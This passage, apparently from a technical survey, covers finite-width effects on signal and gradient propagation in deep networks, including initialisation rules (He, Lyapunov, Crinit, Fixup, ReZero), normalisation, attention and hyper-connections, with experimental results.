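Hanin and Rolnick connected these fluctuations to training. They distinguish two ways in which a ReLU network can fail at the start:

- the mean squared length grows or decays exponentially with depth;
- the squared length varies greatly between the layers of one network, even though its mean is constant.

The weight variance controls the mean squared length, and small errors in the variance compound with depth. When Hanin and Rolnick wrote, the "He normal" option in the Keras library drew Gaussian weights but discarded values beyond two standard deviations, and they report the same of PyTorch. This reduces the variance to 77 per cent of its intended value, which over 100 layers shrinks the mean squared length by a factor of more than 10¹¹.

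The variation between layers depends instead on the architecture, through the sum of the reciprocal widths,

S = 1/N₁ + 1/N₂ + … .

In a network of constant width, S is essentially L/N. Hanin and Rolnick prove that the expected variance of the squared length across layers is exponential in S. For Gaussian weights and small biases, they bound the mean fourth power of the length between e^(S/2) and 5e^(4S). The upper bound is too small for large S. A calculation in their proof implies that, without biases, each layer multiplies this mean by exactly 1 + 5/N. In wide layers the mean therefore grows as e^(5S) and exceeds the stated bound once S is above about 1.6. Their argument depends only on the growth being exponential in S, which it still is.

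This also helps explain why their 100-layer network could start training sooner than a 10-layer one. Each network's width equalled its depth, so S was about 1 in both.

To test S directly, they trained five kinds of network on MNIST, all with He initialisation:

| Widths of the hidden layers | Mean width | S per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating 30 and 10 | 20 | 1/15 |
| 30 in the first half, 10 in the second | 20 | 1/15 |
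| 10 in the first half, 30 in the second | 20 | 1/15 |
| 15 throughout | 15 | 1/15 |
| 20 throughout | 20 | 1/20 |

Hanin and Rolnick used SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 1,024 images, and again counted the epochs to 20 per cent test accuracy, averaging over 100 runs for each architecture and depth. At each depth, the four kinds of network in which S grew by 1/15 per layer took about the same time as one another. The networks with 20 neurons in every layer trained faster at every depth, although three of the other kinds had just as many neurons. When they plotted the time against S instead of depth, the results for all five kinds fell close to one curve. For a given number of neurons or weights, constant width makes S as small as possible.

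This is strong evidence that S predicts how soon a narrow network starts to learn, at least by the lenient criterion of 20 per cent accuracy at a single learning rate. It is weaker evidence that the cause is the expected variance across layers, as proposed, because that variance is a mean over networks and rare networks with huge signals dominate it. In most networks the signal shrinks. At 30 layers, S is 2 for the first four kinds, and the median squared length is about 0.007 under the log-normal law. With 20 neurons throughout, S is 1.5 and the median is about 0.02. Both the variance and the shrinkage depend on S, so the experiment does not show which of them delayed training.

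Hanin and Rolnick's proofs carry over to convolutional networks, with the fan-in replacing N. They checked the part about the mean by passing a CIFAR-10 image through 1,000 random networks for each depth, but did not train any of them.

In a residual network, each block adds the output of its residual branch, multiplied by a scale η that can differ between blocks, to its unchanged input. Hanin and Rolnick prove that the mean squared length grows exponentially with the sum of these scales. If the sum converges, both the mean squared length and the variance across blocks stay bounded at any depth, so the second failure cannot occur without the first.

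Their experiment used branches with a single layer of only five neurons. A plain network that narrow reaches S = 1 after five layers. With η = 1 in every block, the length grew exponentially and training became harder with depth. When η in block b was 0.9^b, 0.75^b or 0.5^b, the length levelled off, and the networks with smaller lengths started training sooner. *On the infinite-depth limit of finite-width neural networks* (2022) simulated another set of residual networks 5,000 times at a depth of 100 and found that the lengths were nearly log-normally distributed even at widths of 2 to 6. The logarithm of the length tended to fall with depth at widths up to 3 and to rise at widths of 4 or more, so typical residual networks need not shrink the signal as plain ones do.

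### Weight variances for a typical network

If He initialisation makes most finite networks shrink their input, one can start with slightly larger weights. Gürbüzbalaban and Hu (2021), in *Fractional moment-preserving initialization schemes for training deep neural networks*, keep the mean of ‖h‖^s constant for a chosen power s between 0 and 2, instead of the mean of ‖h‖². For a wide ReLU layer, each weight then needs a variance of

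2/N + 5(2 − s)/(2N²).

The log-normal law gives the same answer. Multiplying σ_w² = 2 by 1 + c/N raises the drift per layer from −5/(2N) to (c − 5/2)/N. Each layer multiplies the mean of ‖h‖^s by a factor whose logarithm is s/2 times the drift plus s²/8 times the variance 5/N. Setting this logarithm to zero gives c = 5(2 − s)/4. He initialisation is the case s = 2. As s approaches 0, the rule approaches σ_w² = 2 + 5/N, which keeps the median constant. For any s above 0, the typical signal still shrinks, but more slowly as s decreases.

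A larger variance shifts the distribution of log lengths upwards without narrowing it, so every power above s now grows exponentially. With L = N = 100, the rule that preserves the median multiplies the mean squared length by about 12.

Gürbüzbalaban and Hu tested s ≈ 0.8 in ReLU networks with 20 layers of 64 neurons on MNIST. Averaged over 20 runs, training improved clearly over He initialisation during the first 30 epochs. At this L/N of 0.31, the predicted median squared length at the output rises only modestly, from 0.46 to 0.73 of the input's. They also prove that a ReLU network of fixed width outputs zero as its depth grows, whatever the weight variance. All N neurons in a layer are inactive at once with probability 2^(−N), and without biases every later layer then outputs zero. This practically never happens at width 64, but at width 10 about 9 per cent of 100-layer networks contain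 such a layer.

Leaky ReLU avoids dead layers, and for it Kogler and colleagues prove a law of large numbers. In almost every random network, the logarithm of the signal's length divided by the number of layers approaches a fixed number λ, the Lyapunov exponent. They also prove that the remaining fluctuations are Gaussian and grow as √L. Under He initialisation, for a leaky ReLU with slope a,

λ ≈ −C/(4N), where C = (5 − 2a² + 5a⁴)/(1 + a²)².

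For a = 0.1, λ is −0.02 at width 64 and −0.085 at width 16. A hundred layers of width 16 therefore shrink a typical signal to about 0.0002 of its length. Lyapunov initialisation sets the weight variance so that λ = 0, using an integral that is exact at any width. Orthogonal weights also need a correction, but a smaller one.

Since the √L fluctuations remain, Kogler and colleagues propose drawing several candidate networks and keeping the one whose output length is closest to 1 on average over the inputs. The probability that the log of a candidate's output length lies within a fixed distance of zero falls as 1/√L, so the number of candidates needed grows only as √L.

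They tested Lyapunov initialisation at extreme ratios of depth to width. On MNIST, with 100 layers of 10 neurons (L/N = 10), both its Gaussian and orthogonal versions strongly outperformed Glorot's rule, He initialisation and scaled orthogonal weights over 100 seeds. Each network either failed completely or reached about 85 per cent accuracy or more, so the initialisation mostly affected how often training succeeded. Selecting among candidates helped in the first five epochs but not later.

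Selection mattered more when networks with 60 layers of two neurons (L/N = 30) learned a polynomial of degree 5. Always predicting zero gives a squared error of about 3.19. After 10,000 steps, leaving out the worst 20 of 100 seeds, the errors were:

| Weights | Standard scale | Lyapunov | Lyapunov with selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3.18 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Orthogonal | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

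With Gaussian weights at the standard scale, the networks had learned nothing. Few people would choose these architectures, and at width 1,024 λ is only −0.001. The theorems also do not extend to ReLU, where dead layers make the law of large numbers fail, or to tanh, where simulated log lengths are not Gaussian.

### How finite width moves the edge of chaos

The corrections so far apply to the length of one signal, whereas the edge of chaos concerns the distance between two. Researchers disagreed about whether finite width also shifts this edge. Calculations showed no shift at the order considered, while simulations showed the transition at a larger weight variance. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) resolves the disagreement by treating the logarithm of the squared distance as a random walk.

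If two inputs are close together, one layer multiplies their squared distance by

σ_w² × the average over neurons of φ′(z)²η²,

where z is a neuron's pre-activation and η is a standard Gaussian variable, the difference between the two responses at that neuron scaled to variance 1. At infinite width this factor is χ₁. At finite width, three effects of order 1/N change its expected logarithm:

1. The average over neurons fluctuates, and the logarithm of a fluctuating quantity lies on average below the logarithm of its mean. The loss is half the relative variance, which is (3E[φ′⁴]/E[φ′²]² − 1)/N. For ReLU the bracket is 5, and for a linear network it is 2.
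2. The length of the signal fluctuates around its settled value, which changes how far the neurons reach into the flat parts of tanh.
3. The difference between the two inputs is partly aligned with the signal itself, so the largest differences tend to sit at the neurons that are most saturated.

Together they give a drift of ln χ₁ + a₁/N per layer. For tanh with σ_b² = 0.05, a₁ is −1.68. A typical network with 64 neurons per layer on the infinite-width edge of chaos, where ln χ₁ = 0, is therefore in the ordered phase, and 100 layers shrink the squared distance by a factor of about 14.

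To stop the drift, ln χ₁ must equal 1.68/N. Raising σ_w² increases ln χ₁ only slowly, because larger weights also enlarge the signal and push more neurons into saturation. At this point on the edge, an increase of 0.1 in σ_w² adds only about 0.02 to ln χ₁. The required shift is

Δσ_w² ≈ 7.9/N,

almost three times what it would be if the signal stayed the same size. At width 64 this moves the edge from 1.76 to 1.88, and simulations put it slightly higher, at about 1.90. At widths of 256 and above, the measured shift agrees with the formula within statistical error.

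Gradients follow the same walk, because a matrix and its transpose have the same singular values. A random error vector sent backwards through the network therefore changes length with exactly the same distribution as a random small difference sent forwards. This argument does not need Schoenholz and colleagues' approximation that the backward weights are independent of the forward ones. In tanh networks of width 64 initialised on the infinite-width edge, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 0.08 times its value at the output. On the corrected edge, it was 0.83 times that value. For real cross-entropy gradients from MNIST images, the ratios were 0.08 and 0.81.

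The variance of the walk grows by about 3.99/N per layer, and half of this adds to the growth rate of the mean distance over networks, which becomes (−1.68 + 2.00)/N = +0.32/N. On the infinite-width edge, the mean distance therefore grows while the typical distance shrinks, so σ_w² must be lowered to keep the mean constant but raised to keep a typical network critical. The two contributions cancel exactly for the length of a signal in a ReLU network. They do not cancel in a tanh network because fluctuations in signal length persist for several layers, so successive steps of the walk resemble each other and its variance increases. The coefficient +0.32 is rough because rare networks determine the mean, and direct measurements along the edge at widths of 64 and above ranged from about +0.1 to +0.8.

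The earlier calculations, by Grosvenor and Jefferson and by Terin, expanded averages over networks in powers of L/N. Shifting the critical point by an amount of order 1/N multiplies those averages by e^(cL/N), which looks like a small correction, 1 + cL/N, when L is much smaller than N. This factor is recognisable as a shift only when the depth is comparable to the width, where the expansion breaks down. The simulations measured the typical behaviour of single networks. Both sets of results were correct for the quantities they described, but a person training one network needs the typical behaviour.

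The random-walk theory does not require a small L/N. Caesar's simulations with 400 layers of 16 neurons, a ratio of 25, gave a drift within 3 per cent of the prediction. The theory does require the signal length to settle within far fewer than N layers. That condition fails for tanh near the zero-bias end of the edge. At width 16 and a signal variance of 0.02, the measured drift was −0.64/N instead of the predicted −1.02/N. The edge also shifts much more there, by an amount of order 1/√N, because ln χ₁ starts out flat as σ_w² increases. With zero biases, the corrected edge lies at σ_w² = 1.31 for width 64 and 1.13 for width 256, compared with 1 at infinite width.

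Orthogonal weights remove the fluctuations that come from the matrices. At σ_b² = 0.05, a₁ falls to −0.51 and the measured shift is about a quarter of that with Gaussian weights. With orthogonal weights, the measured drift is 13 to 18 per cent weaker than the theory predicts, and Caesar could not identify why.

Pairs of inputs within the same network can still vary a good deal around the typical value. Caesar sent 200 pairs of nearby inputs through each of 1,000 tanh networks with 200 layers of 64 neurons. The distance shrank for 93 per cent of the pairs. About 40 per cent of the variance in the log distance was common to all pairs in a network, and the other 60 per cent differed from pair to pair. In networks like these, redrawing the weights until the network looks good on average can therefore remove only part of the spread.

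### The Crinit training runs

Along the edge of chaos, larger signals make a tanh network more nonlinear but also compress the differences between inputs faster. Caesar measured the effect by sending 128 pairs of inputs, whose initial similarities varied widely, through each network and estimating how much information the final similarities retained about the initial ones. This information stayed constant along the edge until the ratio between the largest and smallest values of 1 − c, where c is the correlation, had shrunk by a factor of about e, and then it fell. The constant level depended only on the network's shape and was close to ½log₂(1 + 1.2N/L) bits per pair, or 1.9 bits at L/N = 0.1 and 0.6 bits at L/N = 1.

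Crinit, the initialisation rule that Caesar builds from these results, uses the largest signal variance within this limit, which is 0.31 for 32 layers and 0.14 for 96. It then raises σ_w² to the finite-width edge of chaos. If this would need a negative bias variance, Crinit uses the zero-bias point of the edge instead. It also makes the first layer's weights smaller than the standard rules do, so that the signal starts at its settled size.

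Caesar trained networks of width 64, without normalisation or skip connections, on MNIST for two epochs using SGD with momentum. Caesar used a pilot run to choose one of three learning rates for each rule. The results come from 100 new networks. Success below means reaching 85 per cent training accuracy.

| Network and initialisation | Test accuracy, L = 32 | Test accuracy, L = 96 | Successes out of 100, L = 96 |
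|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, Gaussian, σ_w² = 1 | 94.4 | 71.3 | 10 |
| tanh, Gaussian, infinite-width edge | 95.1 | 89.3 | 88 |
| tanh, Gaussian, Crinit | 95.2 | 90.3 | 91 |
| tanh, orthogonal, σ_w² = 1 | 95.4 | 94.3 | 100 |
| tanh, orthogonal, Crinit | 95.8 | 95.5 | 100 |
| ReLU, He | 91.0 | 49.1 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, Crinit | 94.0 | 92.5 | 79 |

The networks in the second row use Crinit's signal size and first layer without the 1/N correction. For the 96-layer leaky ReLU, the accuracy is the mean over the 79 networks that did not diverge. The leaky ReLU's slope for negative inputs is adapted to the depth, much as in the work of Zhang and colleagues.

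Crinit clearly beats the standard rules with Gaussian weights, especially at L/N = 1.5, but most of the gain comes from the choice of signal size and the first layer. At 96 layers, the difference of one percentage point between Crinit and the infinite-width edge is smaller than its standard error. Lowering Crinit's learning rate to 0.3 times the value chosen in the pilot raised its accuracy by more, to 91.8 per cent. At 32 layers, Caesar compared 1,000 matched pairs of networks and found accuracies of 95.15 and 95.14 per cent. The correction did make training slightly faster, as networks reached 85 per cent training accuracy in 158 steps instead of 166.

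Control runs separate the effects of the other two ingredients, the signal size and the smaller first-layer weights. One version of the infinite-width rule kept first-layer weights at the standard size and shrank the input instead, which produces the same signals at initialisation. At 32 layers it reached 94.7 per cent, against 94.4 for σ_w² = 1 and 95.1 with the smaller first-layer weights, so the two ingredients contributed about equally. At 96 layers the shrunken input gave 89.2 per cent, so almost all of the improvement over 71.3 came from the signal size. Smaller first-layer weights help because gradient descent changes them by a larger fraction in each step, not because of signal propagation at initialisation.

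The table also shows that switching to orthogonal weights helped deep tanh networks more than any refinement of the Gaussian variance. Orthogonal weights with the plain setting σ_w² = 1 beat Gaussian Crinit at both depths, by four percentage points at 96 layers.

For ReLU, correcting only the weight variance, to the 2.08 that preserves the typical length at width 64, raised the accuracy at 32 layers from 91.0 to 92.0 per cent, in line with Gürbüzbalaban and Hu's result at 20 layers. At 96 layers it made no difference, with 48.0 per cent against 49.1. Restoring the typical length does not narrow the spread between networks or stop ReLU from making all inputs look alike.

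Caesar repeated the experiment at width 32, where the correction is twice as large. At 32 layers (L/N = 1), Crinit and the infinite-width edge were again equally accurate, and Crinit needed 11 per cent fewer steps. At 96 layers (L/N = 3), no Gaussian tanh network trained well. Accuracy was 68 per cent at the infinite-width edge, 66 per cent with Crinit and only 31 per cent with σ_w² = 1. A tanh network at this ratio has one problem or the other, because the infinite-width point shrinks typical distances too much and the corrected edge exists only at signal sizes that compress similarities too much. The adapted leaky ReLU still reached 89 per cent accuracy in the 78 networks that did not diverge.

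On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, Caesar also tuned the weight variance of the standard rules on a validation set. Crinit beat the best tuned version in eight of twelve comparisons and matched it within error in the other four. For tanh, the tuned values were around 1.31, compared with the textbook value of 1. This agrees with the finite-width edge at width 64 but does not isolate the 1/N correction, because without biases a larger weight variance also increases the signal size.

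### Long recurrences

Every result above assumes that each layer has its own independent weights. A recurrent network applies the same matrix W at every step of a sequence, so if W stretches a direction, it stretches it again at each step. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (Seleznova, 2026) calculates the effect exactly for linear recurrences with complex Gaussian weights of variance 1/N, which keeps the signal constant at infinite width. Many models for long sequences contain linear recurrences with complex weights.

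The infinite-width prediction holds as long as the number of steps t is much smaller than √N. When t = c√N, the mean squared length of the signal is multiplied by

(2/c²) × sinh(c²/2).

With N = 10,000, the factor is 1.04 after 100 steps, 1.8 after 200, 10 after 300 and about 180 after 400. A feedforward linear network of the same width with 400 independent layers would have L/N = 0.04 and preserve the mean squared length exactly. Gradients in the recurrence grow by the same factor. With real Gaussian weights, the growth is at least as large, and in simulations ReLU and leaky ReLU recurrences grew even faster.

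In a feedforward network, finite width leaves the mean constant but makes a typical signal shrink once L is comparable to N. In a recurrent network, it makes the mean explode, and the effect appears much earlier. The formula describes a mean, so rare matrices could account for part of the growth. But Bar and colleagues had earlier used the largest eigenvalue of a random matrix to show that an explosion also occurs once t is much larger than √N. Doubling the length of the sequences that a recurrent network can process at this initialisation therefore requires about four times the width, whereas doubling the depth of a feedforward network requires only twice the width.

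## Scaling residual branches, normalisation and attention

A plain layer replaces its input, so any error in the signal's length carries over into every later layer. A residual block adds to its input instead:

x_next = x + βF(x).

F is the residual branch, usually two or three layers, and β is a fixed scale. Adding x unchanged gives signals and gradients a direct route through the network, but the running sum, often called the residual stream, can grow.

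### How fast the stream grows

Suppose F preserves the mean squared length of its input and ends in a random linear layer. Its output then has mean zero for every x, so the cross term between x and F(x) averages to zero. Each block multiplies the mean squared length by 1 + β², so L blocks multiply it by (1 + β²)^L.

| Blocks | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 1/√L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.1 | 2.59 |
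| 100 | 10³⁰ | 2.7 | 2.70 |
| 1,000 | 10³⁰¹ | 21,000 | 2.72 |

With β = 1/√L, the factor stays below e ≈ 2.72 at any depth. In a wide network, the squared size of the backpropagated error grows by the same factor. If the branch ends in a ReLU, its outputs are never negative, so the outputs of different blocks point partly in the same direction and their cross terms don't average to zero. Growth then depends on the sum of the scales instead of the sum of their squares, as in Hanin and Rolnick's residual theorem, and β = 1/√L is too large.

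Small branches also remove most of the random variation caused by finite width. Each block adds a random part with variance of about 4β²/N to the logarithm of the squared length, so the total is about 4/N when β = 1/√L, however deep the network is. With 100 blocks of width 100, the standard deviation is 0.2, compared with 2.2 in a plain ReLU network of the same depth and width. The correlation between inputs also grows less. If each branch contains one ReLU, two orthogonal inputs have a correlation of about 0.25 at the output of a very wide network with β = 1/√L, compared with about 0.99 after 100 blocks with β = 1.

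Multiplying the whole sum x + F(x) by √½ would also keep the squared length constant, but it would halve the original input's share of that squared length at every block. After 100 blocks the share would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, compared with 37 per cent when β = 0.1.

### Normalising the branch input

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the result by their standard deviation. Many networks apply it only to the input of each branch, which is called pre-norm. The branch output then has the same size in every block, however large the stream has become. If each branch adds one unit of squared length, the stream's squared length grows linearly, to about l after l blocks.

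The gradient grows as a power of depth for the same reason. At block l, normalisation divides the stream by about √l, which shrinks the branch's Jacobian by the same factor, so the block multiplies the squared error by about 1 + 1/l. From block l to block L, these factors multiply to about L/l. Over 100 blocks, the squared error at the first block is about 100 times that at the last, instead of 10³⁰ times.

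The drawback is that late blocks do little at initialisation. The second block doubles the stream's squared length, but the hundredth increases it by only 1 per cent and changes the stream's direction by about 6 degrees. Neighbouring late blocks therefore receive almost the same input. Training can change this by enlarging the outputs of the late branches.

### Fixup

In *Fixup Initialization*, Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019) aimed to keep the signal stable and to make one SGD step with learning rate η change the network's output by an amount of order η, whatever the depth.

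To first order, a gradient step with learning rate η changes the output by −η times a sum of matrices, one per layer, applied to the error at the output. None of these matrices has a negative eigenvalue, so the layers' contributions add up instead of cancelling. To keep the total change at about η in a network with L branches, each branch may therefore change the output by only about η/L. Fixup stops the tangent kernel Θ(x, x) from growing with depth.

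A branch with two single-neuron layers shows why this requirement is stricter than preserving the signal. Let F = a₂a₁x with x = 1. The derivative of F with respect to each weight is the other weight, so a gradient step with learning rate η changes F by η(a₁² + a₂²) times the error. Suppose a network has 100 such branches.

- With a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.1, the branch output is 0.1, as if β were 0.1, and the signal is stable. But one step changes each branch by about η times the error, and the network by about 100η times the error.
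- With a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0, the branch outputs nothing at first. One step changes each branch by 0.01η times the error, and the network by η times the error.

Both settings pass a check of the norms, but the first needs a learning rate about 100 times smaller.

In a network with L residual branches of m layers each, Fixup sets the last layer of each branch to zero and multiplies the standard initial weights of the others by L^(−1/(2m−2)). This factor is 1/√L for two-layer branches and L^(−1/4) for three-layer branches. Fixup also sets the classification layer to zero, and adds a few scalar biases and one trainable multiplier per branch. Hongyi Zhang and colleagues found that rescaling the weights was necessary and sufficient for training extremely deep networks, while the other changes helped to match the performance of normalised networks.

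The depth test for Fixup used narrow residual networks on CIFAR-10, with the learning rate of 0.1 usual for batch normalisation. It measured test accuracy after one epoch, with no set threshold. Fixup matched batch normalisation even at 10,000 layers. Two methods that control only the size of the signal could not train networks beyond 100 layers at this learning rate. One was the √½ rule, and the other rescales orthogonal weights until each block's output has a variance of about 1. This supports the argument about updates, although both methods might have trained deeper networks with a smaller learning rate.

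On ImageNet, a 50-layer residual network had a test error of 27.6 per cent with Fixup, 31.5 with Xavier initialisation and 23.6 with batch normalisation. The Fixup network fitted the training images better than the batch-normalised one, so its higher test error was due to overfitting. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, reduced the Fixup network's error to 24.0 per cent and the batch-normalised network's to 23.3. In English–German translation, Fixup and layer normalisation both scored 29.3 on the BLEU scale.

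### ReZero

ReZero replaces β with a trainable number αᵢ for each block, initialised at zero. The network therefore starts as the identity function and satisfies dynamical isometry exactly, even with ReLU (Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues, *ReZero is All You Need*, 2020).

"ReZero is All You Need" analyses a toy network of L layers with one neuron per layer, a shared weight w and a residual scale α. Its output is (1 + αw)^L times the input. If α and w both start at 1, the gradient with respect to w grows like L × 2^(L−1), so a 100-layer network would need a learning rate of around 10⁻³². If α starts at 0, the gradient with respect to w is zero and the gradient with respect to α is proportional to L. The first step then changes only α, and it is enough for the learning rate to fall as a power of depth.

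ReZero alone doesn't meet Fixup's requirement. The derivative of the output with respect to each αᵢ depends on the full, unscaled branch output, so updating all L of them in one step changes the network's output by order ηL. This may be why Bachlechner and colleagues needed a small, constant learning rate for the αᵢ in one of their image networks, which otherwise diverged easily.

ReZero networks with 32 fully connected ReLU layers of width 256 fitted the CIFAR-10 training data 7 to 15 times faster than plain, residual or layer-normalised versions. A 10,000-layer ReZero network also overfitted the training set. The benefit was smaller in convolutional networks that kept batch normalisation. With ReZero, a 110-layer network reached 80 per cent accuracy in 14 epochs instead of 23, and its final error was 5.93 per cent instead of 6.24. A 56-layer network was also faster with ReZero, but its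 final error was slightly higher.

The transformer tests used enwiki8, a text dataset from Wikipedia. A 12-layer ReZero model reached the target of 1.2 bits per byte in 8,800 steps. The original transformer design, which normalises after each addition, took 13,690 steps and also needed a gradual increase in the learning rate. At 64 layers the original design diverged, and so did ReZero with the αᵢ starting at 1. With the αᵢ starting at 0, ReZero trained at both 64 and 128 layers.

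After training, the average size of αᵢ was 0.09 in the 12-layer model and 0.019 in the 64-layer model, close to 1/L in both. Values as large as 1/√L, which is 0.125 for 64 layers, would keep the norm stable at initialisation. The trained values are probably smaller because the branches are no longer independent after training. If their outputs point in similar directions, their lengths add instead of their squared lengths, and a scale of 1/L is needed to keep the sum bounded.

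### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation can make gradients explode at initialisation. In plain ReLU networks with batch normalisation, Luther and Seung measured gradient growth of a factor of 1.47 per layer, which compounds to more than 10¹⁶ over 100 layers. Yang, Pennington and colleagues showed in 2019 that no choice of weight variance or activation function prevents the explosion in wide, fully connected batch-normalised networks without skip connections, though keeping the network close to linear reduces it.

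Yet batch normalisation became popular because it made deep networks easier to train. The main explanation is that deep networks in practice have skip connections, with the normalisation inside the branch. Suppose each branch normalises its input, applies a ReLU and ends in a linear layer with σ_w² = 2. Each branch then adds about 0.68 to the stream's variance over inputs, which reaches about 0.68l at block l. The normalisation divides the branch's squared gradient by this variance, so block l multiplies the total squared gradient by about 1 + 1.47/l. Over L blocks, the squared gradient therefore grows roughly in proportion to L^1.47 instead of 1.47^L. For 100 blocks, that is a factor of several hundred instead of about 10¹⁶.

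The gradient explosion also partly corrects itself in the first steps. If we multiply the weights in front of a batch normalisation by a constant c, the output stays the same and their gradient is divided by c. The gradient is also perpendicular to the weight vector, so each gradient step makes that vector longer. If the first step is 1,000 times as long as the weight vector, the weights become about 1,000 times larger and their gradient about 1,000 times smaller, so the next step changes the weights by only about 0.1 per cent. Yang and colleagues observed that gradients varied far less in size after a single step. But such a step overwrites the initial weights and leaves the layer almost frozen. Engineers therefore often use warm-up, which starts with a small learning rate and raises it gradually.

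Another common remedy sets the trainable scale of the last normalisation in each branch to zero, so that the branch initially outputs zero. In a comparison by Bachlechner and colleagues, a 56-layer network took 39 epochs to reach 80 per cent accuracy with this remedy and 20 without it, and its final error rose from 6.27 to 7.84 per cent. They used the same hyperparameters for every variant, so the remedy might have done better with different settings.

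### How attention makes tokens alike

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and keeps one vector for each. Its blocks alternate two kinds of residual branch. The MLP branch is a small fully connected network that processes each token separately. The attention branch applies a linear transformation to every token's vector, then gives each token a weighted average of the results, with weights that depend on how well pairs of tokens match.

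At initialisation the attention scores are usually small, so with n tokens every attention weight is close to 1/n and each token receives nearly the same vector. If the weights were exactly 1/n, a single attention layer without a skip connection would make all tokens identical. Bachlechner and colleagues point out that at most d of the n × d singular values of the layer's Jacobian would then be nonzero, where d is the number of values per token.

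The skip connection slows the rate at which attention makes tokens more similar. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, tracks the mean squared entry q of a token's vector and the mean product p of corresponding entries in two different tokens from block to block. The cosine between tokens is p/q. With many tokens, their average has a mean square close to p, because the parts in which they differ cancel. Attention therefore adds the same amount to q and to p. If q = 1, p = 0.2 and the attention weights have unit scale, this amount is 0.2 with layer normalisation. Then q rises to 1.2 and p to 0.4, so the cosine rises from 0.2 to 0.33.

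With pre-norm, the cosine between tokens tends slowly to 1 with depth. In Alekseev's recursion, using the default initial weights of a standard vision transformer, which treats image patches as tokens, the cosine rises from 0.5 to about 0.76 after 12 blocks and 0.90 after 128. The calculation assumes exactly uniform attention, very wide layers, and the same cosine between all pairs of tokens.

### Replacing layer normalisation with a pointwise function

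Some recent transformers replace layer normalisation with a function that acts on each activation separately. Dynamic Tanh uses tanh(αh), and Derf uses the similarly shaped error function erf(αh), where α is trainable. Both keep the skip connections at full strength. Alekseev compares how the mean squared gradient grows from the last block back to earlier ones.

In both architectures q grows linearly with the block number b. Under layer normalisation, an MLP branch multiplies the squared gradient by 1 + ½s²/q, where s is the combined scale of its two weight matrices. Attention contributes to q but, in the simplest version of the theory, not to the gradient. The squared gradient at block b of B is therefore proportional to

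(B/b)^ζ, where ζ = ½s²/(½s² + a²)

and a is the combined scale of the attention weights. With the default weights, s ≈ 0.61 and a ≈ 0.31, so ζ = 2/3.

A tanh-like function is flat except near zero. As q grows, the share of entries in the sloping region falls as 1/√q, more slowly than the 1/q of layer normalisation. Block b then multiplies the squared gradient by about 1 + constant/√b. The sum of 1/√b over B blocks grows as 2√B, so the gradient grows as the exponential of a multiple of √B. Alekseev calls this regime subcritical, since the growth is faster than any power of depth but slower than an ordinary exponential.

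| From the last block back to | Layer normalisation | Derf with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Block 32 of 128 | 2.5 | 17 |
| Block 128 of 512 | 2.5 | 280 |

These factors for the squared gradient follow from the large-depth formulas with the default weights. The exponent for Derf is proportional to α√B, so quadrupling the depth requires halving α to keep the same amplification.

With Derf and the same weights, the cosine between tokens settles at about 0.66 instead of approaching 1. The Derf architecture therefore keeps tokens more distinct, but its gradients are less stable, so neither measurement alone is a sufficient check.

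In an untrained vision transformer with 128 blocks, the predicted gradients for real images were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured ones in the middle and late blocks. Alekseev then trained such models on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and compared test accuracy after 10 to 20 epochs without setting a threshold. Pre-norm models learned at about the same speed at every depth tested. Derf models learned more slowly as depth increased and failed when deep enough, and a larger initial α made them fail at smaller depths. At 12 blocks, Alekseev multiplied the initial weights by up to 4, except those that determine the matching scores. Pre-norm models remained stable at every multiplier, but Derf models with a large α became unstable.

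Lower learning rates and longer warm-up helped the Derf models. Reducing α to 0.1 kept training stable but made it much slower. Each setting had only one run, so the tests support the broad trends but do not establish exact limits or final accuracy.

### Hyper-connections in large language models

Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel streams, typically four. Each layer reads a weighted combination of the streams, writes its output back to them with another set of weights, and mixes the streams with a 4 × 4 matrix H. The network learns all these weights and adjusts them to each input. An ordinary residual connection has a single stream and H = 1. With several streams, each layer multiplies the signal by another mixing matrix, which brings back the problem of repeated multiplication.

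In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek measured the gain of the product of mixing matrices in a language model with 27 billion parameters. They defined the gain as the product's largest absolute row or column sum. With unconstrained hyper-connections, the gain peaked at about 3,000, and the loss surged after about 12,000 steps.

Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) make every mixing matrix doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are non-negative and each row and column sums to 1. Such a matrix, or any product of such matrices, preserves the average of the streams and cannot increase their overall norm. The constraint applies throughout training, unlike an initialisation rule.

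Xie and colleagues list norm preservation among the matrix's properties, but they prove only that it never increases a vector's length. For example, a matrix with 0.9 on the diagonal and 0.1 off it preserves the average of two streams but multiplies their difference by 0.8 at each layer, so after 100 layers the difference has shrunk by a factor of about 5 billion.

The constraint is also only approximate. The algorithm alternately rescales the columns and the rows, and Xie and colleagues stop after 20 rounds. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) notes that a finite number of rounds does not guarantee an exactly doubly stochastic matrix. The measured gain was at most about 1.6, still a large improvement on 3,000.

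The 27-billion-parameter model with mHC finished with a loss 0.021 lower than the ordinary residual model's, and DeepSeek reported that training took 6.7 per cent longer. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the ordinary model scored 59.0, unconstrained hyper-connections 63.0 and mHC 63.4. Most of the gain on this test therefore came from having several streams rather than from the constraint.

In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the ingredients in models with 15 billion parameters. The score is an average over five benchmarks.

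| Mixing matrix | Read and write weights | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual connection | None | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| Unconstrained | Learned | 1.657 | 56.2 |
| Doubly stochastic (mHC) | Learned | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| Identity, no mixing | Learned | 1.660 | 55.4 |
| Unconstrained | Fixed | 1.660 | 56.0 |
| Doubly stochastic | Fixed | 1.678 | 52.5 |

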